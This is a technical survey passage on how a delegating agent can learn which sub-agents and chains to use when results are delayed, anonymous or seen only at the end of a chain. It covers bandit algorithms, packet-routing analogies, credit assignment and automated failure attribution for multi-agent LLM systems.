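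## Results that cannot be traced to one choice

So far, agent a has been able to match each result to its task and credit the result to whichever of b and c it had chosen. With onward delegation, results may come back with no sign of which task they belong to. Labelling each task solves this problem. In other cases, a can match a result to its task, but several agents worked on the task and a cannot tell which of them made it fail. It then needs more tasks to learn the same amount, often many more, and it cannot answer some questions about its agents from the data at all.

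### Successes without a task attached

Suppose a delegator sees only that seven tasks succeeded in the past hour, not which ones. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) models this problem. In each round the delegator picks an arm, and the task earns a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives after a random delay. At the end of the round the delegator sees only the sum of the rewards that have just arrived, not how many tasks contributed to it or which arms those tasks went to.

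Frequent switching between arms is fatal here. Take b with a success rate of 90% and c with 70%, and let every result arrive exactly 40 tasks late, which a does not know. If a alternates between 40 tasks for b and 40 for c, all the successes that arrive during b's turn come from c. Agent b then appears to succeed 70% of the time and c 90%, and more data only confirms the error. With turns of 200 tasks, only the first 40 results in each turn are strays, so b appears to succeed 86% of the time and c 74%. With turns of 1,000 the figures are 89% and 71%. (If a knew that the delay was always 40, it could simply count back. The problem is only hard when delays vary.)

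So the algorithm of Pike-Burke and colleagues keeps the same arm for a long stretch. It works in phases and starts with a tolerance ε of one half. In each phase it gives every remaining arm an unbroken run of tasks, drops any arm whose average lies more than ε below the best one, and then halves ε. By the end of phase k, each remaining arm has received about

C₁ ln(nε²)/ε² + C₂ kτ̄/ε

tasks, where n is the total number of tasks, τ̄ is the average delay, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the usual number needed to separate two arms that differ by ε. The second allows for strays. Each phase shifts the expected total for an arm by at most τ̄, so after k phases the arm's average is off by at most kτ̄ divided by its number of tasks, and the second term keeps this error below the tolerance.

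The regret is of order

Σ (ln(nΔᵢ²)/Δᵢ + τ̄ ln(1/Δᵢ)),

summed over the inferior arms. Delay is still only an added term, but a small gap no longer makes that term small, as it did for labelled results. For the four-arm delegator with gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a delay of 40, the delay term comes to 205 lost successes before constants, while the labelled penalty was at most 24.

This algorithm also requires the delegator to know the average delay, or an upper bound on it, and the total number of tasks, whereas Delayed-UCB1 needed no information about the delays. If the delegator also knows the longest possible delay, and that delay is not too large, another version improves the worst-case regret to order √(Kn ln K) + Kτ̄, which matches the labelled case. This version adds a "bridge period" after each phase, in which it keeps assigning tasks but discards the results, so that late results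 from one phase do not distort the next. All these guarantees assume that every arm has the same delay distribution, which is unlikely when sub-agents delegate to different depths.

In simulations with two arms that succeed 50% and 60% of the time, the algorithm's regret settled at a constant multiple of the regret of a method with labels, but that multiple can be large. With exponentially distributed delays averaging 50 tasks, one version took almost 250,000 tasks to drop the worse arm.

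### One result in several pieces

A coding agent's change may pass its tests today and then cause three bug reports over the following weeks, mixed with reports about other agents' changes. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, analyse the adversarial form of this problem. An opponent splits the loss from each choice into pieces and spreads them in any way over that round and the next d rounds. The delegator sees only the sum of the pieces that arrive in each round.

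The method again keeps the same arm for a block of rounds, this time at least 2d + 1. Pieces of loss from earlier arms can no longer arrive after the first d rounds of a block, so the last d + 1 rounds contain losses from the current arm only. The sum over those rounds is at most 2d + 1, so dividing it by 2d + 1 gives a loss between 0 and 1, which an ordinary bandit algorithm can use. The block lengths are random because an opponent who knew where the blocks began could concentrate the losses in the early rounds, which the method does not measure.

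The resulting regret is of order √((d+1)Kn), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. With labelled results, the regret is of order √((d+K)n). For four arms, a d of 40 and 10,000 tasks, the two expressions give 1,281 and 663, so losing the labels roughly doubles the regret. With 20 arms, losing them nearly quadruples it. The method also requires the delegator to know d. For an unknown d, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite a bound of order n^(2/3), which is ten times √n at a million tasks.

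*Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Garg and Akash, 2019) studies stationary arms whose rewards arrive in pieces. One of its two algorithms changes UCB1 only by giving the arm with the highest index a run of k tasks before the delegator recomputes the indexes. Stray pieces of reward then shift an arm's average by at most d/k, and the extra regret is of order Kd · √(n/ln n). The other algorithm eliminates arms in phases, as Pike-Burke and colleagues do, and reduces the extra regret to order Kd · ln n. At 10,000 tasks, √(n/ln n) is about 33 and ln n is about 9. Both algorithms need to know d.

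A delegator can avoid all of these problems with a task identifier. Agent a attaches a unique number to each task, every agent copies the number into whatever it passes on, and the result comes back with the number on it. Agent a then knows which arm it chose for that task, so the methods for late but labelled results apply. If a result arrives in pieces, a can add up those with the same number, although it has to wait for the last one. The problem returns if a sub-agent merges two tasks into one or starts a new task without copying the number. The identifier also connects a result only to a's own choice, so it doesn't show which agent further down made a mistake.

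### The whole chain as one arm

The UCB1 proof requires results that belong to the chosen arm and have a fixed expected value. A complete chain meets both conditions if a can dictate the entire route and the agents on it are stationary, because the route then has a fixed success rate and its end-of-chain result is the feedback UCB1 needs. In the running example, the arms would be the three routes, and the logarithmic guarantee holds unchanged.

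Treating each chain as an arm creates many arms. With five candidates at each of four levels, there are only 20 agents but 5⁴ = 625 chains, and a fifth level would multiply the number of chains by five again. UCB1 needs 625 tasks to try each chain once. If every other chain is worse than the best by 0.1, the UCB1 bound stays above the loss from always using a bad chain until about 7.9 million tasks, compared with about 7,100 when there are two arms.

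Treating each pass-through chain as a separate arm is wasteful, because only the last agent affects the result. If a can see which agent executed the task, the 625 chains reduce to five arms. In a serial chain, all four agents affect the result, so all 625 chains can have different success rates.

Treating chains as separate arms also ignores the agents they share. Two chains with three of their four agents in common will usually have similar success rates, yet UCB1 doesn't use results from one to estimate the other. To use the overlap, the delegator must judge the agents themselves, and end-of-chain feedback is a poor basis for that.

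### Judging one agent by the chain's results

A delegator uses a serial chain of L agents, each of which succeeds independently with probability p. It wants to estimate one agent's success rate, and for now we assume it knows the other L − 1 rates exactly.

With per-step feedback, it sees that agent's own result on each task. After N tasks, the variance of its estimate, the average squared error due to chance, is

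p(1 − p)/N.

With end-of-chain feedback, it sees a success with probability p^L. To isolate the one agent, it divides the observed success rate of the chain by p^(L−1), the rate for the others. Dividing an estimate by a number divides its variance by the square of that number, which gives

p^L(1 − p^L) / (N · p^(2L−2)).

The ratio of the two variances is the factor by which end-of-chain feedback raises the number of tasks needed for the same precision:

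(1 − p^L) / (p^(L−1)(1 − p)) = 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^(L−1).

The sum on the right has one term per agent in the chain, and each term is larger than the one before. The factor is not much more than L when the agents are reliable, but it grows exponentially with L when they are unreliable.

| Agents in the chain | Factor at p = 0.9 | Factor at p = 0.7 | Factor at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
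| 2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 15 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 17.5 | 63 |
| 10 | 16.8 | 80 | 1,023 |

A delegator needs 100 tasks with per-step feedback to estimate a 90% success rate with a standard error of three percentage points, and about 790 tasks with feedback only at the end of a chain of six agents. If all six agents succeed half the time, it needs about 280 and 17,500 tasks, respectively, because only one task in 64 succeeds and the 63 failures reveal almost nothing about any particular agent.

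UCB1 can do even worse than this factor because its bonus ignores the low variance of rare successes. Suppose two chains of six agents differ in only one agent, and the two candidates for that position have success rates 0.1 apart. If the other five agents each succeed half the time, the gap between the chains is 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.003. The number of tasks in the UCB1 bound, 8 ln n/Δ², is then 1,024 times as high as when the two candidates are compared on their own. The bound on regret rises only 32-fold, because each mistaken choice adds 1/32 as much regret.

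The derivation makes the favorable assumption that the delegator knows the other agents' success rates. Without this knowledge, the delegator cannot work out each agent's rate from the chain's success rate, however precisely it measures that rate. For example, a chain of two agents with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 succeeds 45% of the time. So does a chain with those rates swapped, or one with rates of 0.75 and 0.6. All three produce the same distribution of results, so the delegator could not tell which agent is the weak one even after sending a million tasks through this chain.

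Not knowing which agent is weaker does no harm while the delegator is only deciding whether to use this chain, but it matters once the delegator wants to replace an agent. Suppose a newcomer could do either job with a success rate of 0.7. Replacing the agent that succeeds half the time raises the chain's success rate to 63%, while replacing the other lowers it to 35%. To find out which agent is which, the delegator has to try a different combination of agents and accept the resulting failures.

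### What packet routing shows about per-step feedback

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback comes from computer networks. *Stochastic Online Shortest Path Routing* (Talebi, Zou and colleagues, 2013) considers a source that sends packets to a destination over unreliable links. Each attempt to send a packet over link i succeeds with an unknown probability θᵢ, and the packet is resent until it gets through, so the average delay on the link is 1/θᵢ. A packet's total delay is the sum of the delays on the links in its path. Regret is the extra delay compared with always using the best path.

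They compare three classes of policy:

| Who chooses the route | Feedback | Lower bound on regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source, for the whole path | Total delay only | c₁ ln N |
| The source, for the whole path | Delay on each link | c₂ ln N |
| Each node, for the next link | Every success and failure on every link | c₃ ln N |

Here N is the number of packets. The bounds hold in the long run for any policy that does reasonably well on all networks, and for each class there are policies that reach them. The result is

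c₁ ≥ c₂ = c₃.

So letting each node decide where the packet goes next is no better than having the source pick the whole path, if the source sees the delay on each link. Talebi and colleagues call this surprising, because a node can give up on a link after a few failed attempts and a source cannot. One possible explanation is that attempts on a link are independent. A failed attempt gives a little information about θᵢ, but it doesn't make the next attempt any less likely to succeed. Once the estimates of θᵢ are accurate, a node gains nothing by leaving the path the source would have chosen.

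Per-step feedback makes a much larger difference by comparison. One example uses a "line network", in which every packet makes the same sequence of hops and the only choice is between parallel links. It has two links for the first hop and one for each later hop. A lower bound on the ratio c₁/c₂ was computed for each of a million random sets of link probabilities. With six hops, observing per-link delays cut the regret by a factor of at least 1,500 on average.

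The factor of 1,500 comes from the form of the bounds, not from the number of paths, since this network has only two. As in the result of Lai and Robbins, the regret from an inferior link is the extra delay it causes divided by the information provided by one packet sent over it. When the delay of each link is observed, that information is the divergence between the delays of the two competing links. When only the total is observed, it is the divergence between two sums of six delays, and the random variation of the other five hides most of the difference. The factors of 8 and 63 derived above have the same cause. They are much smaller, but they apply to chains of equally good agents, while a random draw sometimes includes a link that hardly ever works. A few extreme networks may account for much of the average over such draws, and the gain in a typical network could well be smaller.

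With end-to-end delays, the source also cannot tell which link on its path has which success probability. The definition of c₁ treats a network in which two links on the best path have swapped success probabilities as indistinguishable from the original as long as packets take that path. The source can recover the set of probabilities from the distribution of the total delay, but not their order. Pass-or-fail results contain less information, because the source can recover only the product of the probabilities from them.

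Several things limit how far these results carry over to delegation. The bounds are asymptotic, and Talebi and colleagues say that the known policies that reach them perform rather poorly over realistic periods and are too slow to compute for large networks. Delays add up along a network path, whereas a serial chain fails as a whole if one agent fails. The links are also stationary and make no choices, unlike a sub-agent that picks the next sub-agent in its own way.

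The finding that c₂ = c₃ also depends on information that nodes in a delegation chain usually lack. In the hop-by-hop class, each node decides using the full history of every link, including links it never used. In a delegation chain, b and c ordinarily each know only the results of their own tasks. Nodes in the hop-by-hop class also see the result on each link, while a sub-agent that delegates onward may see only whether the task eventually succeeded. None of the three classes combines decisions at every hop with separate records and end-of-chain feedback, so the theorem doesn't show that sub-agents can delegate onward without loss of performance.

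The paper gives practical algorithms for a delegator that does get per-step feedback. One, KL-SR, computes an optimistic estimate of the delay on each link and sends the packet along the path with the smallest total. It reaches the lower bound in line networks and is quick to compute. Thompson sampling did slightly better on average in the paper's experiments, though its regret sometimes varied widely between runs.

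### Learning from totals when chains share agents

A delegator who sees only the total can still use the overlap between chains. Liu and Zhao (2012), in *Adaptive Shortest-Path Routing under Unknown and Stochastically Varying Link States*, show how to do this when costs add up. Each chain can be written as a list of zeros and ones that records which agents are in it. The expected cost of a chain is a linear function of its list, so the expected costs of a few well-chosen chains determine those of all the others.

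With five candidates at each of four levels, measuring 17 chains is enough to estimate the cost of every other chain. These can be any starting chain and the 16 chains that differ from it by one agent. The cost of a chain that differs from the starting chain at all four levels is the sum of the costs of the four corresponding one-change chains, minus three times the cost of the starting chain, so any error in the starting chain's cost is tripled. Liu and Zhao avoid this by using a barycentric spanner, a set of 17 chains chosen so that every other chain is a linear combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1. Their algorithm tests these chains in rotation on a slowly growing schedule and otherwise uses the chain with the lowest estimated cost.

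The regret grows logarithmically with the number of tasks and polynomially with the size of the network. But the bound contains the cube of the number of test chains, and with 17 test chains that is 4,913, more than the 625 chains in the network. At this size, the bound is therefore no better than that for treating every chain as a separate arm. It is better in deeper networks, because the number of chains grows exponentially with depth. A variant that tests slightly more often has regret proportional to the number of test chains. Its regret grows faster than logarithmically with the number of tasks, but the difference can be made arbitrarily small. Unlike the basic algorithm, the variant doesn't require knowing the smallest gap in advance.

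Later work dropped the assumption that costs are stationary. Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, let an adversary set the cost of every link in every round, even in response to the delegator's earlier choices. The delegator still sees only the total for its path. They give the first efficiently computable algorithm whose regret is, with high probability, of order

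√(|E| · n · log(number of paths)),

where |E| is the number of links, and they prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. For four levels of five candidates, the expression is √(186n), while a standard adversarial algorithm with one arm per chain has √(625n). That is an advantage of less than two. For ten levels, with nearly ten million chains, the advantage is about 90. (These figures ignore constants and the logarithmic factors in |E|.)

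All of this is for quantities that add up, such as time or money spent, so a delegator could apply it directly to choose the fastest or cheapest chain. Success in a serial chain is a product, and the natural remedy is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. *Learning Best Paths in Quantum Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that transmit fragile quantum states, where a path's quality parameter is the product of those of its links. Some of these networks allow measurements only on whole paths, not on single links. For these, the paper's algorithm measures several paths, takes the logarithm of each estimate, and uses linear regression to estimate the parameters of the links. It then discards paths until one remains, which is the best with high probability. The algorithm aims to identify the best path with few measurements, not to keep regret low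 while it learns.

The trick cannot use single pass-or-fail results, because a failure scores 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The delegator instead has to send many tasks through each test chain and take the logarithm of the average result. If a chain succeeds with probability q, the standard error of that logarithm after N tasks is roughly √((1−q)/(qN)). For four agents that each succeed 90% of the time, q is 0.66, and about 52 tasks bring the error down to 0.1, or 10% of the chain's success rate. All 17 test chains together take about 900 tasks. For four agents that each succeed half the time, q is 0.06, and the same precision takes 1,500 tasks per chain, or 25,500 in all. So regression can replace per-step feedback with fairly few tasks when the agents are reliable, but the number needed rises quickly as they become less reliable.

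### When one failure spoils the whole chain

In the extreme case, each level has two candidates, one that always does its part correctly and one that never does. With per-step feedback, a single task identifies the right candidate at every level, because the delegator sees whether each choice was correct. With end-of-chain feedback, every chain except one fails, and the delegator can't tell from a failure which choices were wrong. No statistical method can recover that information, so the delegator can only try chains until one works, as with a combination lock. This takes 512 tasks on average with ten levels and more than half a million with twenty. With four levels and five candidates at each, one of which works, it takes 313.

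Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a general version of this. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and "offline" means that the learner works from a fixed set of past runs. If a run of H steps succeeds only when every step does, and the learner sees only the final result, then for some problems its expected shortfall in success rate is at least

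¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

after n runs. To get the shortfall below one eighth with 20 steps, it needs more than 260,000 runs. This holds even though nothing is random about how one step leads to the next and the past runs include the right choice at each step reasonably often.

The guarantees change when each step contributes a separate amount to a total score. Ren and Xie show that the learner then needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs to come within ε of the best achievable total, where H is the number of steps. The known lower bound with per-step feedback is of order H³/ε², so seeing only the total adds a factor of H, or about six for a chain of six steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by converting data with total rewards into data with per-step rewards, with a loss polynomial in the number of steps. Both results require that the past runs cover the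 relevant choices well.

A delegator that assigns tasks as it learns is in the online setting, where it chooses its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning from totals is also tractable there, with a number of runs proportional to H³/ε² and to a quantity called coverability. Coverability is small if a limited set of typical situations and actions represents everything that different policies would lead to. If it is large, additive scores are no longer enough to make learning tractable. In a two-step problem they construct, where the reward depends on d features of the situation and the action, about d²/ε² runs suffice with per-step feedback, but the number is exponential in d with only the total. They also warn against fitting per-step scores to the totals first and then exploring as if those scores were measurements.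 In the worst case, this method gets stuck on choices that never reveal its mistakes, however long it runs.

A delegator with a serial chain may be able to change which case it is in by changing how the final check scores the task. If the check awards points for each correct part, the result behaves more like a sum, but if it returns only pass or fail, the lock-like cases remain possible. Real chains lie in between, because few sub-agents fail every time.

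Many chains stop at the first error and report which agent failed. This feedback is much more useful than a bare failure, though it falls short of a result for every agent. The delegator learns that every earlier agent succeeded but learns nothing about the later ones. *Combinatorial Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Wen and colleagues, 2015) analyses this case, with email routing as an example, where the sender can learn which link was down.

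Their algorithm, CombCascade, keeps a UCB1-style index for each agent, capped at 1, and picks the chain with the highest product of indexes. Its regret is at most

(L/f*) · Σ (4272/Δₑ) · ln n + a constant,

where L is the length of the longest chain, f* is the success rate of the best chain, and the sum runs over the agents outside the best chain, with Δₑ the smallest gap of any inferior chain that contains agent e. The number of chains doesn't appear. The factor 1/f* is there because the delegator sees the later agents only when the earlier ones succeed. In a chain of six, the last agent's result is visible in 59% of tasks if the others succeed 90% of the time, and in 3% if they succeed half the time.

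The constant of 4,272 makes the guarantee nearly useless for short chains. With five candidates per level, a best chain whose agents each succeed 90% of the time, and gaps of 0.1 throughout, the bound is lower than that of plain UCB1 on whole chains only when there are at least eight levels. CombCascade performs better in practice than its bound suggests. In a small simulation with two chains of two agents each, it found the best chain in all three settings that Kveton and colleagues report, while an algorithm that added failure rates instead of multiplying success rates settled on the wrong chain in one of them. The analysis also assumes that agents fail independently, which is doubtful for sub-agents that run on the same language model. In one of the three settings, two agents always failed together, and CombCascade still learned the best chain, though with higher regret.

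## Assigning credit and blame inside the chain

CombCascade requires feedback showing which agent failed first. When the delegator sees only the final result, it has to work out each agent's contribution some other way. If it finds a way, it can run UCB1 or Thompson sampling on single agents instead of whole chains and avoid the high regret that comes with end-of-chain feedback. The guarantees then apply to the labels the delegator gives its agents, and to real successes only if those labels are right.

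### Fixed shares by position

Oren gives the example of an oil company that hires a firm to find a ship, and the firm outsources the choice of crew. If the expedition fails, the oil company has to decide how much to blame the firm and how much to blame its subcontractor. Burnett and Oren (2012) tested fixed rules for this in *Sub-delegation and Trust*. After each task, an agent updates its trust in everyone further down the chain, with a weight based on their position. The rules give every agent full weight, give each an equal share, give everything to the first or last agent, or make the shares rise or fall along the chain.

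In the introductory example, Alice asks Bob to book a hotel, Bob asks Charlie, and Charlie asks Debbie, who picks a bad one. Two weighting schemes did best in the simulation: falling weights, which blame Bob the most and Debbie the least, and full weights, which blame all three fully. Intuitively, Debbie deserves the most blame and Bob the least. A likely reason for the result is that an agent only chooses its direct neighbour, so it mostly needs to know how tasks sent to that neighbour turn out. With full weights, however, a group of agents could pass a task around among themselves before giving it to someone capable, and all of them would get full credit.

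A fixed rule for splitting credit can't identify the weak agent in a serial chain. Suppose trust in each agent is a Beta belief, and each task adds a weight w, instead of one, to the agent's successes or failures. If an agent's weight never changes, w cancels out of its average. In a chain of two agents with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, both have a recorded success rate of 45% (0.9 × 0.5), whatever their weights. The weights only affect how quickly the beliefs narrow. With a weight of one third, a belief is as wide after 30 tasks as it would be after ten with a weight of one, so Thompson sampling explores for roughly three times as long.

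An agent's record also depends on its partners. If an agent with a success rate of 0.9 always works with a partner at 0.5, its chains succeed 45% of the time. An agent at 0.6 with a partner at 0.9 succeeds 54% of the time and looks better. If both agents work with each partner equally often, their chains succeed 63% and 42% of the time, which ranks the agents correctly, but half of all tasks then go through the weaker partner.

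In a pass-through chain, the delegator can avoid this problem by giving full weight to the agent that executed the task, provided it can see which agent that was.

### Changing one agent at a time

A more direct test of whether an agent caused a failure is to correct its work and see whether the task then succeeds. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define blame this way in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would succeed with that step corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones allowed to adjust. When a run has several decisive errors, they blame the agent that made the earliest one.

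A delegator that uses such labels should leave an agent's record unchanged whenever an earlier agent gets the blame. Suppose two agents in a serial chain fail independently, each half the time. When both fail, the label names only the first. If the delegator records a success for the second agent whenever it isn't blamed, that agent appears to succeed 75% of the time. Skipping the rounds in which the first agent is blamed gives the correct 50%. Labels used this way contain the same information as a chain that stops at its first error, so the CombCascade bound applies if the agents fail independently.

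A delegator can also rerun the task with one agent's output replaced, rather than imagine the correction. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent methods that use such replays or compare repeated runs. A single rerun is weak evidence, because language-model agents may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. If failures are due to chance and not to a hard task, a chain of two agents with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 succeeds on 45% of plain reruns. Correcting the weaker agent's output raises this to 90%, a difference that a handful of reruns would reveal. Correcting the stronger agent's output raises it only to 50%, which would take many hundreds of reruns to detect. Some tasks also can't be repeated safely. Tomašev and colleagues mention financial trades, deleting databases and emailing outsiders as actions with irreversible effects.

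The effect of a replacement depends on who else is in the chain. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, deals with this by averaging an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Take the same two agents, and suppose that stand-ins with a success rate of 0.7 can fill either place:

| Team | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Two stand-ins | 0.49 |
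| Stronger agent and a stand-in | 0.63 |
| Stand-in and weaker agent | 0.35 |
| Both agents | 0.45 |

The stronger agent adds 0.14 if it joins first and 0.10 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.12. The weaker agent's Shapley value is −0.16. The two values sum to −0.04, the difference between the real team and the two stand-ins, and the weaker agent is the one to replace because its value is negative.

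For L agents there are 2^L such teams, or 64 for a chain of six, and the delegator has to estimate each team's success rate from many tasks. It can save effort by drawing one order at random and running a task twice, with and without the agent in question. The difference between the two results is −1, 0 or 1. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it satisfies the conditions of the UCB1 theorem as long as the agents and the stand-ins are stationary. However, each difference requires two runs, often with a team the delegator would not otherwise use, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the successes lost in those runs.

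### BOAD: using a judge's verdict as the reward

A language model can also read the record of a run and judge each agent's contribution. *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines such a judge with a bandit algorithm to assemble teams of software agents. The delegator, called the orchestrator, receives a bug report and can call sub-agents for jobs such as finding the faulty code or editing it. The run succeeds only if the repaired program passes all of its tests.

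Each candidate sub-agent is an arm. In every round, the algorithm computes the UCB1 index for all candidates and selects the three with the highest. Claude 4 then writes orchestrator instructions suited to these three, and the team works on 12 bug reports. In each round, Claude 4 also invents a new candidate with probability θ/(θ + number of candidates), where θ is a constant, so additions become rarer as the pool grows. Each new candidate goes through a warm-up to improve its description so that orchestrators know how to call it.

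After each run, Claude 4 reads the record and labels every sub-agent that took part 1 if it helped and 0 if it didn't. A sub-agent's score for the round is the average of these labels. If one sub-agent finds the right file and another then botches the repair, the first can still get a 1. Scoring each sub-agent by the share of its runs that succeed would reward free riders, which do little but happen to work with good partners.

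Xu and colleagues ran 20 rounds, which took about 12 hours, and kept the two sub-agents with the highest average scores. They tested the team on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real bug reports, and on 300 more recent ones from SWE-bench Live. All the systems in this table use the same model, Seed-OSS-36B:

| System | Solved on Verified | Solved on Live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 49.8% | 12.3% |
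| Sub-agents designed by hand | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Sub-agents found by evolutionary search | 46.0% | 17.0% |
| BOAD | 53.2% | 20.0% |

The gain over a single agent on Live is about 2.6 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. On Verified the gain is only about one standard error. Better instructions account for part of the gain, since improving the single agent's prompt without adding sub-agents raised its score on Live to 16.3%. More sub-agents didn't help, as teams of one and three also reached 16.3% and a team of five fell to 13.7%.

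The most direct test of credit assignment replaced the judge's scores with plain success rates when choosing the final team. The two sub-agents with the highest success rates solved 15.3% of the Live problems, compared with 20.0% for the two the judge rated most helpful. For teams of three, the figures were 11.3% and 16.3%. Each difference is between 1.5 and 2 standard errors, so neither is conclusive alone, but the judge's choices did better at both team sizes, and the differences are large in practical terms.

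The UCB1 guarantee contributes little to these results. After 20 rounds, UCB1 is still mostly rotating through the sub-agents, since even one that took part in every round would have an exploration bonus of about 0.55. The theorem also doesn't cover this use of UCB1, because a sub-agent's expected score changes with its partners. Even if it did, it would limit the loss of "helpful" labels, not of solved problems.

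### How often automated judges blame the right agent

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this kind of judging, called Who&When. It contains 184 records of failed tasks from 127 teams of language-model agents. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each record, which took them 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per record. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

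The paper tested three ways of using a language model as the judge: showing it the whole record, showing it one step at a time until it finds an error, and repeatedly asking it which half of the record contains the error. With GPT-4o, showing the whole record was best at finding the responsible agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%, compared with 12% to 29% for random guessing, depending on the type of team. Going step by step was best at finding the exact step, with an accuracy of 14.2%. On the longest records, of around 100 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

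Accuracy has improved considerably since then. DeFA maps which later steps used each earlier step's output, then follows suspected errors through this map to the final answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces errors backwards from the failure, looks separately for agents stuck in loops, and then assesses, for up to four candidates, whether a correction would have saved the task. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how each agent used the information it received.

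| Method | Test records | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, best for each column | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, generated teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all records | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Average of five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
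| Deng and colleagues | Part of Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Newer models account for part of this progress. The simplest of the original methods, which reads the whole record at once, found the right agent 62.5% of the time when Deng and colleagues ran it with GLM-5.2, the model used for the DeFA figures in the table.

The high scores in the last row come from artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the 12,326 failed runs in Who&When Pro were made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping only the cases in which the task then failed. The faulty step is therefore known for certain, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. The same simple method finds the right step in 18% of the Who&When records and 70% of the Pro records. Guo and colleagues also found that 636 of 811 Pro runs from one team revealed the answer, because the inserted step was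 the only one that didn't match the coordinating agent's notes. They removed those notes before testing.

Longer chains are harder to judge even with the new methods. On Pro runs from the same team, BLADE found the right step in 79% of the runs with four to seven agent steps and in 56% of the longer ones. A delegator therefore gets the least reliable labels on long chains, where end-of-chain feedback is also weakest.

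### What wrong labels cost

Suppose a judge gives each agent a pass or a fail on every task, and a random fraction r of these labels is wrong. An agent with a success rate of μ then appears to succeed at the rate

μ(1 − r) + (1 − μ)r = r + (1 − 2r)μ.

The gap between any two agents shrinks by the factor 1 − 2r. If r is below one half and the same for all agents, their order stays the same and regret still grows logarithmically. But the number of tasks in the UCB1 bound, 8 ln n/Δ², rises by

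1/(1 − 2r)²,

which is 6.25 for r = 0.3. The regret bound rises by the same factor, because each wrong choice still costs the full gap in real successes. For two agents with a true gap of 0.1, the bound falls below the loss from always using the worse agent only at about 54,500 tasks, instead of 7,100.

The damage is greater for reliable agents, because the wrong labels also add noise. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, its results have a variance of 0.09. If 30% of the labels are wrong, it appears to succeed 66% of the time, and the variance rises to 0.22. Estimating its success rate with the same precision takes 15.6 times as many tasks as it would with correct labels. The factor is exactly 6.25 only for an agent that succeeds half the time.

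A judge that names one culprit per failure needs a slightly different calculation. Suppose it names the right one of L agents with probability q and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. The differences between the agents' shares of the blame then shrink by the factor

(qL − 1)/(L − 1).

Take a team of four in which one agent causes 40% of the failures and the others cause 20% each. A judge with 72% accuracy attributes 34% of the failures to the weak agent and 22% to each of the others. The weak agent still stands out, but identifying it takes about 2.5 times as many failures as with a perfect judge, for the same confidence. At the 2025 accuracy of 53.5%, it takes about seven times as many. This fits a result from Zhang and colleagues. When they added up the verdicts for one team, all three methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, despite many mistakes on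 single records.

Errors do much more harm when they fall on particular agents. Suppose an agent has a success rate of 0.8, but the judge records one in five of its successes as failures, perhaps because its reports are hard to follow. Its recorded success rate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, below that of a correctly judged rival at 0.7. UCB1 then settles on the rival. Regret is linear, as with a time-out that is too short, and the delegator loses 100 successes per 1,000 tasks.

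The ranking reverses when the share of misrecorded successes exceeds the gap divided by the better agent's success rate. Here that threshold is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. With a gap of 0.02 it would be 2.5%, so even a small bias can reverse the ranking of two similar agents. An overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal this bias. In the team totals of Zhang and colleagues, one of the three methods misidentified the two most blameworthy agents, which may be a sign of such bias.

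A delegator can look for bias by having people check a random sample of each agent's labels. By checking 100 of an agent's successes, they could measure a 20% error rate to within about four percentage points. This would take about 46 hours per agent at the 27 minutes per record that the Who&When experts needed, and it would still miss a bias of two or three points.

### Checks at each handover

Checking each agent's work as it is handed over avoids the need to reconstruct the cause of a failure later. Tomašev and colleagues include verifiable execution and performance monitoring in their delegation framework. The monitoring may be continuous, periodic or triggered by certain events. They note that a delegator can check computer code or a mathematical proof automatically, while open-ended research needs a trusted agent or expensive oversight. They also want sub-agents to question ambiguous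 requests instead of passing them on. Otherwise a small misunderstanding can spread down the chain.

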